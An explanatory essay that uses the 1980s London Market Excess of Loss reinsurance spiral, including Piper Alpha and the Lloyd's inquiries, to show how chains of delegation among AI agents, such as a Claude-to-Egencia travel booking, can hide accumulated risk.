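# How chains of delegation can hide accumulated risk among interacting AI agents

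## What are reinsurance and AI delegation?

In a delegation chain, one party hands a task to another, which may hand part of it on again. AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions as well as write text, now work in such chains. One agent receives a request, passes parts of it to other agents or software tools, and combines the results. Even if every party stays within its own risk limit, the chain's total risk may grow without anyone seeing how large it is.

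Insurers ran into this question decades before AI agents existed. In the London market of the 1980s, they had insured one another so many times that a single loss could come back to the same firms repeatedly. Insurers call this episode the London Market Excess of Loss (LMX) spiral. Understanding it requires knowing how an insurer ordinarily passes on a loss.

### Insurance, reinsurance and retrocession

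An insurer collects a premium and promises to pay if a stated loss happens. The amount it could have to pay is its exposure. A single oil platform or storm can create an exposure larger than any one insurer's capital could bear. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* describes two ways of sharing it. Several insurers can each take on a proportion of the risk from the start, or one insurer can take on more than it wants to keep and buy its own insurance, called reinsurance, for the surplus. A reinsurer can also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession.

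The usual contract for catastrophes is excess of loss reinsurance. The reinsurer pays the part of a loss above an agreed amount, up to a limit. The buyer bears the part below that amount, which is called the retention.

In an example using Bain's proportions, an insurer covers a factory for £100 million. The insurer keeps the first £50 million of any loss and buys reinsurance for the other £50 million. The reinsurer keeps the first £25 million of that and buys retrocession for the remaining £25 million from a third company, which passes none of it on. If a fire does £40 million of damage, the insurer bears the whole loss. If it does £60 million, the insurer pays the owner in full and recovers £10 million from the reinsurer.

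Suppose the factory burns down. The owner claims £100 million from the insurer, the insurer claims £50 million from the reinsurer, and the reinsurer claims £25 million from the third company. These claims add up to a gross loss of £175 million, which counts the same damage again each time a company passes part of it on. Each company's net loss is what it bears after recoveries. The insurer loses £50 million and the other two lose £25 million each, for a total of £100 million, the value of the factory.

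A gross figure larger than the damage, as in this example, is normal wherever reinsurance pays out. But Bain assumes in this arithmetic that no company takes part at more than one stage. If a company does, part of the loss it passed on can return to it, as happened in London.

In practice, reinsurance comes in layers, often with a different reinsurer for each. HMRC's *Lloyd's Manual*, the British tax authority's guide to the market, gives the example of a layer covering claims between £10,000 and £50,000, which insurers write as "£40,000 excess of £10,000". The next layer would start at £50,000. Higher layers normally cost less, because fewer losses are big enough to reach them. Their results also vary more from year to year. The reinsurer of a high layer pays nothing in most years, but when a claim does come, it is likely to be large compared with that year's premium.

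The number of layers an insurer should buy depends on its probable maximum loss, which is the largest loss it can reasonably expect from a portfolio. The underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and on what terms, estimates this figure. For a single oil platform, the estimate may equal the full sum insured, since one accident can destroy the whole platform. For houses across a whole country, it will be far lower than the sum of the policies, because no single storm will destroy them all. The underwriter's worry there is accumulation, the build-up of many exposures that one event can trigger together. Ten thousand household policies along one stretch of coast are separate contracts, but they are close to being a single risk if a hurricane hits.

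If an insurer underestimates its probable maximum loss, it bears the excess itself. For example, an insurer might have £500 million of cover on coastal houses, and its underwriter might put the probable maximum loss from a storm at £100 million. The insurer retains the first £10 million of the loss and buys reinsurance for the next £90 million. If a storm then costs it £130 million, the reinsurers pay £90 million and the insurer pays £40 million, four times the retention it chose. The retention caps what the insurer pays only until the reinsurance runs out, and the amount of reinsurance it bought was based on an estimate of the worst case.

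### Lloyd's of London

Lloyd's of London, where much of this business took place, is a market rather than an insurance company. It grew out of a seventeenth-century coffee house where, as HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's* recounts, merchants and ship owners shared the risk of losing ships and cargoes by signing at the foot of a slip of paper. Outsiders later put in capital to support the signatories.

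By the 1980s the outsiders were investors called Names, who backed insurance with their personal wealth and had unlimited liability for a share of the losses. According to HMRC, every member of Lloyd's was an individual on these terms until 1994. Some Names worked in the market as professionals, while external Names only contributed capital.

Names did business through syndicates. A syndicate was a group of members, sometimes several hundred, for whom one underwriter accepted risks and which a managing agent ran. It had no legal personality and formed for a single calendar year, though usually much the same group formed again the next year. HMRC explains that each member took a proportionate share of the profits and was liable for the same share of the losses, but not for other members' shares. Names commonly joined several syndicates to spread their risk, which works only to the extent that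 the syndicates are exposed to different events.

Business reached the underwriters through brokers. A broker took the slip first to a leading underwriter, who set the premium and signed for a share, and then to other underwriters, who followed the leader's rate. Pearson (2019) adds in *Delusions of competence*, a history of the market's crisis, that large broking firms owned most of the managing agencies and so controlled the syndicates they were selling to. He also reports that Lloyd's decided in 1970 to lower the wealth it required of new Names, the people who put up the money, and that membership grew from 6,000 to more than 32,000 by 1988. Many of the new Names were less rich than their predecessors and knew little about insurance. A Name who might have to sell their house was therefore several steps removed from the underwriter who signed the slip.

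### AI agents and sub-agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind AI assistants, takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts with the tools available to it and observes the outcome. A program that answers once and stops is not an agent under this definition.

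A model acts through tool calls, because it cannot itself do things such as book a flight. It writes a request in a set format, for instance to search for flights from Manchester to Lisbon on a given date. The software around the model runs the search and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to work out its next step.

An agent can also hand work to another agent. An orchestrating agent divides a task and gives the parts to its sub-agents. Programmers use this arrangement daily. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, each sub-agent has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using sub-agents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and file contents. A sub-agent normally starts without the main conversation's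 history. It may open dozens of files, but according to Anthropic, only its final message goes back to the agent above it. Sub-agents can also have different permissions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a research sub-agent that can only read files.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority to act and responsibility for the result, as well as dividing up the work. It also, they say, raises the question of who is accountable if the result is bad. They sort tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can check the outcome or undo it. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. They also separate narrow requests from broad ones. A delegate with a broad request may have to break it down further and pass parts on, so a chain can grow longer than the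 first delegator planned.

Long chains were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, except mainly in software development. When a customer-service system used several agents, one typically forwarded the whole original request to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. These findings cover a selection of firms at one point in time, and the field changes by the month. Business travel already offers a more elaborate example.

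### One business trip, three hand-offs

In July 2026 American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which manages travel for companies, connected its booking service Egencia to Anthropic's assistant Claude. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) reports that an employee can ask Claude to look through the coming month's calendar, suggest itineraries and help book the trips within company policy. The request passes through three hand-offs, the points where a task moves from delegator to delegate.

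The employee gives Claude the task in a sentence or two of ordinary English, along with permission to read the calendar and book in the employee's name. The data are the calendar appointments. Claude returns a proposed itinerary and, once the employee agrees, a confirmation. The connector also accepts requests from a company's own AI agents, so an agent can take the employee's place.

Claude then hands the travel part to Egencia's AI, using the mechanism described in *Amex GBT launches Claude AI connector for bookings* (Lagonsin, 2026). Claude calls Egencia as a tool through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol. Claude makes this call like any other tool call, but the system behind the tool interprets the request and makes its own plans. Egencia receives Claude's version of what the employee wanted and must ask for or guess anything Claude leaves out, such as the departure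 airport. The traveller's own credentials authorize the request. Egencia applies the employer's travel policy and the traveller's profile, then returns flight and hotel options or a completed booking. It also feeds the results into the employer's travel reports.

Inside Egencia, a coordinating layer splits the request among specialist agents for flights, hotels and booking. The flight agent needs cities, dates and a fare ceiling, but not the calendar. The hotel agent needs a district and a number of nights. These two only search, so a mistake by either does little harm until somebody acts on it. The booking agent needs the authority to commit the employer's money. The agents return fares, room rates and a booking reference, which the layer combines into one answer for Claude. Amex GBT says the layer responds to tasks of several steps in under 25 seconds on average and sequences its tool calls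 with above 80% accuracy, so up to a fifth of the sequencing may be wrong.

### Inside one company and across companies

Reid and colleagues consider the most important feature of any link between agents to be whose boundaries it crosses. When one organisation runs every agent, it can set all the permissions, read all the records and switch the whole system off. When several organisations work under shared rules, each controls its own agents and relies on a contract or a platform's terms for the rest. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and each side has to check the other itself or proceed without checking.

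The business trip crosses these boundaries within seconds. The employee and Claude work inside the employer's own account. Anthropic supplies the model, but Reid and colleagues count a company and its AI vendor as jointly running one agent. The request to Egencia leaves the company, and from there the employer depends on what Amex GBT has agreed to do. The specialist agents are again under a single organisation's control, but that organisation is Amex GBT, so the employer cannot stop one of them itself. Once another company has accepted a booking, the employer cannot simply take it back. It has to ask for a cancellation through a help desk or a lawyer, which is slower.

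In a Forrester survey commissioned by Amex GBT, 78% of business technology managers named governance and auditability as major barriers to approving autonomous AI. Skift (2026), a travel-industry publication, attributes the early arrival of AI booking in corporate travel to the policies, approvals and audit trails that companies already had, which a consumer's agent has to guess at.

Consumer agents are arriving anyway. Booking.com's agent Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*), so one request can commit a holidaymaker to several unrelated businesses. Some of those businesses may refuse to deal with agents. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, Stoltz (2026) reported in November in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. A company without such a ban may not know that it has joined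 a chain of delegation. Reid and colleagues warn that as soon as a customer sends an agent to a service built for humans, that service acquires an agent it does not govern.

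## How did the London reinsurance spiral work?

In the factory example, the claims stopped at a third company because it had bought no cover of its own. In London in the 1980s, claims often didn't stop this way, because the companies that sold retrocession also bought it from one another. The same loss could keep circulating among them, and this circulation is the spiral.

Stanard and Wacek (1991), in *The Spiral in the Catastrophe Retrocession Market*, describe a market with three levels and place the spiral at the top. Ordinary insurers bought catastrophe cover from reinsurers, which bought theirs from a small group of specialists, including some Lloyd's syndicates. The specialists also bought cover from one another, so a loss that reached one of them could pass to another. Stanard and Wacek, both actuaries working in reinsurance, begin with the smallest market in which this can happen.

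### Two companies that reinsure each other

Companies A and B have each promised to pay up to $1 million of other reinsurers' catastrophe losses. Each also buys cover from the other for up to $1 million of losses above $500,000. A therefore expects to pay the first $500,000 of its losses from any catastrophe and pass the rest to B, and B expects to do the same with A. Then a hurricane costs each of them the full $1 million.

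In the first round, A keeps $500,000 of its loss and claims the other $500,000 from B. B does the same with A. If the claims stopped there, each would have halved its loss.

In the second round, B's $500,000 claim reaches A. It comes from the same hurricane, and A has already used up its retention, so A claims the whole amount back from B. That uses up the last of A's cover. B does the same, so in the third round another $500,000 reaches each company. Neither has any cover left, so each has to bear that loss itself.

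| Round | New claims on A | A passes to B | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

B's figures are identical. Together the two companies have received $4 million of claims, which is their gross loss. Their net loss is $2 million, the amount the hurricane originally cost them. Each has lost $1 million, as it would have without reinsurance.

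This is because A got its cover in exchange for a promise of the same size. Before that, A had $1 million of promises. Afterwards, it had $2 million of promises and $1 million of cover. No outside company had agreed to bear any of the loss, so the exchange could not reduce the two companies' combined potential loss.

Buying more cover from each other would not have helped. With $10 million of cover each, they would have traded the same $500,000 back and forth twenty times before running out. The gross loss would have been $22 million, and the net loss would still have been $2 million. Stanard and Wacek call the principle "conservation of net losses". The amounts that everyone finally keeps add up to the original loss, however many claims they make on each other.

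### How much leaks out at each round

In a real market, some of the loss leaves the circle at each round because someone keeps it. This is leakage. To measure it, Stanard and Wacek imagine a hundred or more spiral companies that differ only in size, so that one set of percentages describes them all. Around them are outsiders, companies that accept some of the spiral companies' losses and do not pass them back. Three letters stand for the ways out of the circle:

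- q is the share of every claim that the spiral companies pass to outsiders under quota share contracts, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of each claim, large or small.
- p is the share of their own excess of loss cover that the spiral companies keep, either because the contract requires it or because they could not find enough reinsurers to take it all.
- r is the share of the remaining excess of loss claims that falls on outsiders.

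Suppose all three are 5% and a $100 claim reaches a company that has already used up its retention. Outsiders take $5 under the quota share, leaving $95. The company keeps 5% of that, or $4.75, and claims the other $90.25 from its reinsurers. Outsiders pay 5% of this claim, about $4.51. The remaining $85.74 falls on other spiral companies as a new claim.

So the fraction that returns is (1−q)(1−p)(1−r), and the leakage factor, w, is whatever does not return:

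w = 1 − (1−r)(1−p)(1−q)

In this example w is about 14%. The total of all the claims follows from it. Call the loss that first reaches the spiral companies X₀, and their combined retentions R. The first set of claims they make on one another is

X₁ = (1−r)(1−p)[(1−q)X₀ − R]

The retention comes off only here, because it applies once to each catastrophe. After that, every round is (1−w) times the size of the one before it, so the claims form a geometric series:

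G = X₀ + X₁ + (1−w)X₁ + (1−w)²X₁ + …

As long as w is above zero, the terms shrink, and 1 + (1−w) + (1−w)² + … adds up to 1/w. The gross loss is therefore

G = X₀ + X₁/w

Stanard and Wacek apply this to an initial loss of 1,000 with a retention of 100. They first assume there are no outsiders, so p is the only leak. If the companies keep 10% at each round, they bear the first 100, keep 90 of the remaining 900, and claim 810 from one another. The next rounds bring claims of 729, then 656, and so on. The claims after the first loss total 8,100, for a gross loss of 9,100.

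If they keep only 1%, the first claims on one another come to 891, not much more than before. But each round is now 99% as large as the last, so the claims shrink far more slowly. The gross loss is 90,100. The net loss is 1,000 in both cases.

Even a few outsiders make a large difference to these results. Suppose they take 1% of every claim by quota share and 1% of the excess of loss claims. If the spiral companies keep 10% at each round, their combined net loss falls from 1,000 to 855. If they keep 1%, it falls to 400 and the outsiders pay the other 600, because the loss goes round many more times and the outsiders take their share each time.

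Stanard and Wacek also work through a $5 billion disaster, of which about $2.2 billion reaches the spiral companies. Outsiders have a 5% quota share and 5% of the excess cover, but they end up with 47% of that $2.2 billion. An outsider that judged its exposure by the percentage on the contract would have greatly underestimated it.

### When the cover runs out

All these sums assume that the companies have enough cover to keep passing claims on. Every contract has a limit, however. If L is the total cover the spiral companies have bought, a loss dies away inside it only when

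(1−q)X₀ − R < wL

The left side is the part of the initial loss that remains after the quota share and the retention. The right side is the most that can leak away before the cover is exhausted. If the left side is larger, some of the loss is still circulating when the cover runs out. That loss goes "out the top", and the companies holding it at that point must bear it on top of the retention they chose.

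With 10% leakage, the loss of 1,000 stays within the cover only if the cover exceeds 9,000. With 1% leakage, the cover must exceed 90,000. A and B had no leakage, so no amount of cover from each other could have protected them.

Much of London's business was close to that extreme. According to Stanard and Wacek, companies in the non-marine market commonly kept 10% of their cover, so they passed 90% of each returning claim on to their reinsurers. Companies in the marine market, which also insured oil platforms, commonly kept nothing and passed on the whole claim. They also had smaller retentions and higher limits, which made their spiral more severe.

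Claims took years to go round the spiral. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) reproduces figures that a working party of actuaries published in 1988 on Hurricane Alicia, which struck the United States in August 1983. A reinsurer with no retrocession business knew 82% of its total loss by that December. A leading London reinsurer's recorded loss grew to ten times its December 1983 level within a year, 24 times by December 1985, 37 times by 1986 and 40 times by the end of 1987. The direct insured loss from the hurricane had settled fairly quickly, but claims for the same damage kept coming round again.

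### Who was left with the loss

The companies in Stanard and Wacek's model are all alike, so they all run out of cover at the same time. Real companies ran out at different times, and a small example from a loss review at Lloyd's, which Bain quotes in the working-paper version of his study, shows why the order matters.

A and B again reinsure each other, this time for $9 million in excess of $1 million, but only A has insured the damaged property, for $3 million. A keeps $1 million of the loss and claims $2 million from B. B keeps $1 million and claims $1 million from A. That last $1 million then goes back and forth until A has claimed all $9 million of its cover. B still has $1 million of cover, but the remaining claim is with A, which has none left. Settling the $3 million loss takes $20 million of gross payments, and A bears $2 million of the loss and B $1 million.

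*Insurance Spirals and the London Market* (Bain, 1999) extends this to a whole market. Two hundred insurers, the insiders, cover an oil rig for $1,200 million, or $6 million each. Each insider keeps the first $1 million of its loss and buys reinsurance for the other $5 million. A hundred outsiders join the insiders in selling the first $1.5 million of this reinsurance. The insiders sell the other $3.5 million to one another.

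Fifty of the insiders buy no more cover. The other 150 each buy another $5 million, bringing their individual totals to $10 million, well above anything the rig could cost them directly. All 200 insiders sell these top layers, including the fifty who have no cover at that level themselves.

The table gives Bain's totals for insured losses of different sizes, with the loss per company that follows from his assumptions.

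| Insured loss | Total claims | Each of the 50 insiders loses | Each of the 150 insiders loses | Each outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $200m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| $300m | $600m | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| $301m | about $1,300m | $1.02m | $1m | $1m |
| $550m | $2,300m | $6m | $1m | $1m |
| $1,200m | $2,950m | $9.25m | $4.25m | $1m |

If the damage is $200 million or less, the insiders' retentions cover all of it and nobody makes a reinsurance claim. Outsiders pay all of the next $100 million, but only after many rounds of claims. In each round, outsiders pay a third of the claims and insiders pay the rest, then claim again on their own reinsurance. Each extra dollar of damage therefore produces four dollars of claims, one from the original claim and three from claims between reinsurers.

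Once the damage reaches $300 million, the outsiders have paid all they agreed to pay. Suppose the damage is $1 million more, or $5,000 for each insider. Only the insiders sell cover for losses this large, and each passes on its whole share. Each insider claims $5,000 from the others and receives claims for $5,000 from them. They repeat this 700 times, until each has used up $3.5 million of cover. By then total claims have risen from $600 million to about $1,300 million, and no company has yet borne any of the extra $1 million.

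Then the fifty insiders with less cover run out. They have to keep the claims they are holding and go on paying the other 150, to whom they sold the higher layers. So the fifty bear all of any insured loss between $300 million and $550 million. At $550 million, each of them has lost $6 million, while each of the 150 has lost only the $1 million it meant to keep. Without reinsurance, each of the 200 would have lost $2.75 million. The circulation left the total loss unchanged but put more than half of it on fifty companies.

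Above $550 million, the 150 have also exhausted their cover. Every insider then keeps its further losses, and claims rise only in line with the damage.

Bain's hypothetical companies are all the same size and share every layer evenly, unlike those in any real market, but the actual losses were at least as lopsided. Bell cites a 1992 inquiry for Lloyd's, led by Sir David Walker, that identified 87 syndicates with substantial business of this kind. Fourteen of them, about one in six, bore 91% of the group's £215.7 million loss for 1988 and 81% of its £1,166.6 million loss for 1989. The comparison is rough because these totals cover whole years rather than single disasters, and choosing the worst fourteen afterwards makes any set of results look concentrated.

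The companies at the top of the market also had the least capital. Stanard and Wacek cite a 1986 American industry study that estimated who would pay for two successive $7 billion hurricanes. Ordinary insurers would bear 35% of the loss, primary reinsurers 21%, and retrocession companies, by far the smallest of the three groups, 44%.

### Why high layers were no safer than low ones

The usual reason for charging less for high layers, that fewer losses reach them, no longer holds in Bain's example.

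Only other insiders sell the part of an insider's cover between $1.5 million and $5 million. If claims did not circulate, the damage to the rig would have to pass $500 million to trigger a claim on the lowest slice of this cover, and $1,100 million to trigger one on the top half-million. When claims circulate, both slices pay out as soon as the damage passes $300 million. Nobody keeps any of the loss between the bottom of this cover and the top, so whatever enters at the bottom goes through every layer in full, and all the layers have the same chance of a claim.

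The effect is weaker elsewhere in the programme. In the lowest layers, outsiders keep part of each claim, so the chance of a claim still falls with height, but more slowly than usual. Above $5 million, the chance falls again because the fifty have begun to keep the claims that reach them. Bain concludes that where reinsurers pass claims on in full, the premium should be the same for every layer.

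In London, premiums were still lower for higher layers, partly because underwriters had no practical way of knowing how the contracts beneath them fitted together. Bain describes how an underwriter who did understand could sell cover on a low layer, buy cheaper cover on a high layer against the resulting claims, and keep the difference at little or no risk. These trades added claims to the spiral without adding anyone willing to absorb them.

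The 1988 working party found much the same when it modelled a real property account. In Bell's summary, cutting the size of a claim by more than half did little to shorten the spiral. Quite small claims could use up a company's entire reinsurance programme.

### What a spiral needs

Companies that reinsure one another create a spiral only if a loss can return to companies that have already passed it on, those companies keep little of it at each step, and there are few outsiders to absorb it.

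Bain uses storms in Europe and Japan to show how risk can return to the companies that passed it on. If European reinsurers swap some of their storm risk with Japanese reinsurers, both sides are safer, since one storm will not hit both places. But if the Japanese reinsurers pass the European risk back to Europe, a European storm hits the same companies twice. Bain quotes a London underwriter who wrote that the amounts placed overseas were insignificant and that foreign reinsurers often reinsured them back in London anyway.

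How long a loss circulates depends on how much of it each company keeps. Bain notes that a spiral could in theory arise even if all reinsurance were proportional, with each company passing on a fixed percentage of every claim. It would soon fade, because companies would keep a significant part of the loss at every round. Under an excess of loss contract, a company that has used up its retention passes on all further covered loss, unless it has agreed to bear a share of its own cover. Many London underwriters kept their retentions very low, so even moderate losses exceeded them.

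A later court case gives an idea of how few outsiders there were. Pinsent Masons' *Equitas v R&Q* describes it as a test case about 26 contracts caught up in the spiral, in which the court accepted actuarial models as a way of proving what reinsurers owed. Bell reports that the actuary whose model the court considered assumed that spiral companies had taken all of the cover in 95% of the layers and 90% of it in the other 5%. On those assumptions, only about 0.5% of a claim left the spiral at each round, on average. By Stanard and Wacek's formula, every dollar of claims the companies first made on one another would then grow to $200, provided their cover was high enough. It was seldom anywhere near high enough, so losses exceeded it.

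### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea off Scotland, and killed 167 people. Marthinsen (2018), who was then a claims handler at one of the leading insurers, recalls in *Piper Alpha* that the direct insurers paid for the platform that September, but the reinsurers took years to pay. Bell, again citing the Walker inquiry, reports 43,000 claims on 11,500 policies within the spiral, nearly four per policy.

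Estimates of the direct loss differ mainly in what they include. Marthinsen puts the total at $1.6 billion, made up of about $1,354 million for the owners' own losses and expenses and £163 million for liabilities to other people. Lloyd's *Piper Alpha* page, Bell, and one of Stanard and Wacek's tables give $1.4 billion, which probably leaves out most of the liabilities. *Oil on troubled waters* (2004), from the law firm bulletin CMS Law-Now, gives approximately $1.5 billion. Stanard and Wacek also mention $1 billion, but only for the direct loss to the London market. The economist John Kay, in *Same old folly, new spiral of risk*, puts the initial charge to Lloyd's at about $1 billion.

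Estimates of the gross loss vary much more, and the early ones are hard to compare with later ones because claims were still circulating. Redmond (1990) reported an estimate of about $7 billion. In November 1990, Stanard and Wacek put the gross loss at $10 billion or more and mentioned projections of up to $30 billion. According to Bell, the Walker inquiry put it as high as $15 billion, and CMS Law-Now gives the same amount. Kay gives about $16 billion, and Marthinsen more than $16 billion.

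These numbers fit the usual summary that the claims came to about ten times the direct loss. Kay's two figures give sixteen times because they compare the whole market's claims with only Lloyd's share of the direct loss.

The Piper Alpha claims probably stopped at around ten times the loss because company after company ran out of cover. In Stanard and Wacek's formula, leakage of roughly 10% a round could also produce a multiple of ten, but that is unlikely to be the explanation here because Piper Alpha was a marine loss, and the marine companies kept little or nothing of what they passed on.

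Redmond pointed out that the $7 billion was not a real cost, since the final bill for a loss does not depend on how insurers reinsure it. The Walker inquiry agreed that circulating the claims had not increased the net loss. The circulation did add some expense, though, and it required cash. Under new rules, Lloyd's syndicates had to pay claims within seven days, while the money from their own reinsurers normally took about 28 days to arrive. A syndicate could be certain of recovering a claim in full and still be unable to pay it on time, so some borrowed. By October 1989, fifteen months after the fire, the worst-hit syndicates were asking their Names for money.

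## Why could the underwriters not see what they owed, and what changed?

Even after syndicates began asking their Names for money, people in the market did not know how much it had lost until about 1991. Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Underwriters could have added up the promises they had made, but many never did, and most of the people around them earned more when the underwriters wrote more business. But even a careful underwriter could not work out how much of a given disaster they would pay for, because that depended on contracts they had never seen.

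Much of the evidence comes from two inquiries that Bell summarises. In October 1988, three months after Piper Alpha, the working party of actuaries reported on how the London market reinsured itself. The Walker committee, which Lloyd's set up in February 1992, investigated complaints that insiders had run the spiral for their own benefit and left outside Names with the losses. It reported in June 1992.

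### Records that nobody kept

Lloyd's supervised its syndicates by their premium income. Walker's committee objected that this did not show how much a syndicate could lose. In the higher layers an underwriter might charge 2% of the cover, so £1 million of premium could mean £50 million of exposure. If competition then pushed the rate down to 1.5%, the same premium would mean nearly £67 million of exposure, and a supervisor who looked only at premiums would see no change. In 1988 some rates did fall by as much as a quarter.

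Lloyd's also limited how much premium each Name could take on, based on the funds the Name had deposited, but it did not limit how much the Name could lose. Bell describes a Name who committed £40,000 to a marine syndicate run by the agency Rose Thompson Young. That Name lost between £126,000 and £164,000 on the syndicate's 1988 business, and between £174,000 and £282,000 on its 1989 business.

When underwriters sold cover to one another, they relied mainly on a standard questionnaire, which dealt mostly with the premiums the buyer earned from each type of business and each region. The working party warned that these figures were a poor measure of exposure, partly because of a custom called payback. After a large claim, the buyer repaid its reinsurer over several years through higher premiums. A high premium could therefore reflect past hurricane losses as much as the risk of future ones,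 and by the time the money reached the retrocession companies, nobody could separate the two.

Marine underwriters made matters worse by taking on growing amounts of "incidental" non-marine business and reinsuring it under whole-account contracts, which cover all of a syndicate's business. A company that thought it was reinsuring ships and oil platforms could end up paying for storm damage to houses.

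Lloyd's had no records that would have revealed this. Walker's committee found no historical data on how individual syndicates had performed, and no records identifying the syndicates that specialised in this business or the Names who worked in the market. The committee had to write its own definitions and apply them to incomplete information, so its count of 87 syndicates with substantial business of this kind depends on those definitions.

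London's underwriters were about as careful as other insurers of the time. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), insurers and reinsurers were still using premiums to estimate catastrophe losses when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. StrategicRISK's *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it* reports that many insurers did not use computers for underwriting in 1988.

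But underwriters could work out the most they could lose to a single disaster without a computer. Suppose an underwriter had sold twenty contracts that a Florida hurricane could trigger, each with a limit of £2 million. One hurricane could cost the syndicate at most £40 million on those contracts, before its own reinsurance. The underwriter only had to know which contracts a hurricane could trigger and add up their limits.

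### Reasons not to look

Few people in the market stood to gain from doing that sum. Brokers earned about 10% of the premium each time they placed a contract, and Insurance Law Monthly's *Allocation and the 'LMX spiral'* notes that these commissions absorbed much of the premium income over successive placements. If each reinsurer had spent everything it received on its own cover, an initial £100 would have shrunk to £90 after one placement, £81 after two, and about £48 after seven. In practice, reinsurers kept part of the premium, so the money ran down more slowly, but each placement still left less to pay for the same risk.

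Walker's committee found that the agents had their own reasons to want this business. It raised the premium income of the managing agents who ran the syndicates, cost little to administer, and brought in cash long before claims arrived. Members' agents, who advised Names on which syndicates to join, earned more when they placed more of their clients' capacity. Thousands of new Names were joining Lloyd's, and the spiral could absorb their money. By Bain's figures, premiums that Lloyd's syndicates paid one another for reinsurance rose from 9.1% of the market's gross premiums in 1984 to 16.1% in 1990.

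Bain cites suggestions that underwriters had to accept other people's reinsurance to place their own. Some also faced limits on the share of premium income they could spend on reinsurance, so they took on exposure without buying enough protection.

The business had also seemed profitable for several years. Underwriters expected about five major catastrophes every 25 years, and none had struck between Hurricane Alicia in 1983 and the storm that hit southern England in October 1987. Many regarded the highest layers as almost riskless. Walker's committee wrote of an "anaesthetisation to risk". Lloyd's accounting practices encouraged this, because syndicates normally waited three years before closing the books on a year's business. An underwriter could keep selling cover at 1988 prices while nobody yet knew how the 1988 contracts would turn out.

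The committee found no evidence of a conspiracy, and none of this required one. Insiders did better than outsiders, but only on a small scale, and some members' agents lost as heavily as their clients. Pearson, however, writes that unscrupulous underwriters could move their worst risks to "dustbin" syndicates of outsiders and their best to "baby" syndicates of insiders. He also blames overconfidence and herding, which the custom of following a leading underwriter's rate reinforced. If the leader charged far too little for a high layer, everyone who signed afterwards made the same mistake.

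### Totals that no one could calculate

The underwriter with twenty contracts could know that a hurricane would cost at most £40 million, but even with perfect records they could not know whether a particular hurricane would cost £2 million or the whole £40 million.

Walker's committee found that a reinsurer could be certain only of a contract's retention, limit and premium. How much of a disaster reached the contract depended on what cover other companies had bought, how much each of them kept, and whose cover ran out first. Asking those companies would not have solved the problem, because many were wrong about their own accounts, as the judge observed in a later case about the underwriting agency Bromley. Bain notes that some large reinsurers refused to cover other reinsurers' excess of loss business because they could not obtain the information they needed to price it.

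Professional advisers did no better. In the summer of 1990, the Dutch group NRG was considering buying Victory, a London reinsurer with heavy spiral business. It hired a firm of actuaries and a firm of accountants to examine Victory's finances, then bought Victory for £140 million. Victory had reserves of about £24 million, but losses on the part of its business that included the spiral came to £360 million. By March 1993, Victory had stopped writing new business outside life insurance. NRG sued its advisers. The court held that, with one exception by the actuaries, the advisers had assessed Victory's reserves to the standards of the time, because even experts then understood the spiral imperfectly.

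Underwriters also learned of losses only as the claims reached them. Insurers can normally add up a hurricane's damage within months, but the working party thought the leading London reinsurer whose Alicia loss kept growing might have to wait ten years for its final total.

John Emney, a leading underwriter of this business, proposed a remedy in the working party's report. Once a loss reached the second layer of any contract covering another reinsurer's excess of loss business, the company that sold the contract would estimate its total exposure to that event. It would add a fixed percentage, set aside that amount as a reserve, and immediately notify its own reinsurers on every layer that the estimate reached. If the estimate proved too high or too low, the company would correct it.

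The London market never adopted the idea. Emney did not claim that it would forecast the loss precisely, and it could not have shown who would finally pay. The estimates would also have counted the same damage many times, because each company would have included claims it expected to pass on. But they could have given a reinsurer on a high layer a rough warning within months, in time to raise prices or stop selling more of the same cover.

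### Bad luck or bad underwriting?

The underwriters' defenders blamed an unforeseeable run of disasters, and the market was certainly unlucky. Bain cites an actuary who put the chance of a year with catastrophe losses worse than those of 1987 at 1 in 3, 1988 at 1 in 20, 1989 at 1 in 125 and 1990 at 1 in 47.

But bad luck doesn't explain why Lloyd's bore so much of the loss. An independent estimate for 1984 put Lloyd's probable share of a major American storm at 15.1%. When Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, Lloyd's bore about 36% of the loss. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Hugo also hit the Caribbean, but the gap is large. Bain attributes London's growing share partly to its low prices for high layers, which encouraged reinsurers elsewhere to send their risks there.

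The courts considered the bad-luck defence in *Deeny v Gooda Walker*, in which 3,095 Names sued the agents responsible for four Gooda Walker syndicates. The group's senior underwriter, Derek Walker, should not be confused with Sir David. According to The Independent's *Law Report*, Mr Justice Phillips held in October 1994 that an excess of loss underwriter must plan how much exposure the syndicate will run and monitor the business well enough to know whether it is following the plan. The plan would normally use reinsurance to reduce gross exposure to a chosen net figure. An underwriter could deliberately accept losses in some years, but had to tell the Names so and say how large those losses might be.

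The Gooda Walker underwriters had relied on past experience, which the judge considered a poor guide to catastrophes because catastrophes follow no pattern. He found their exposure negligent because it was "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk", not merely because it was large.

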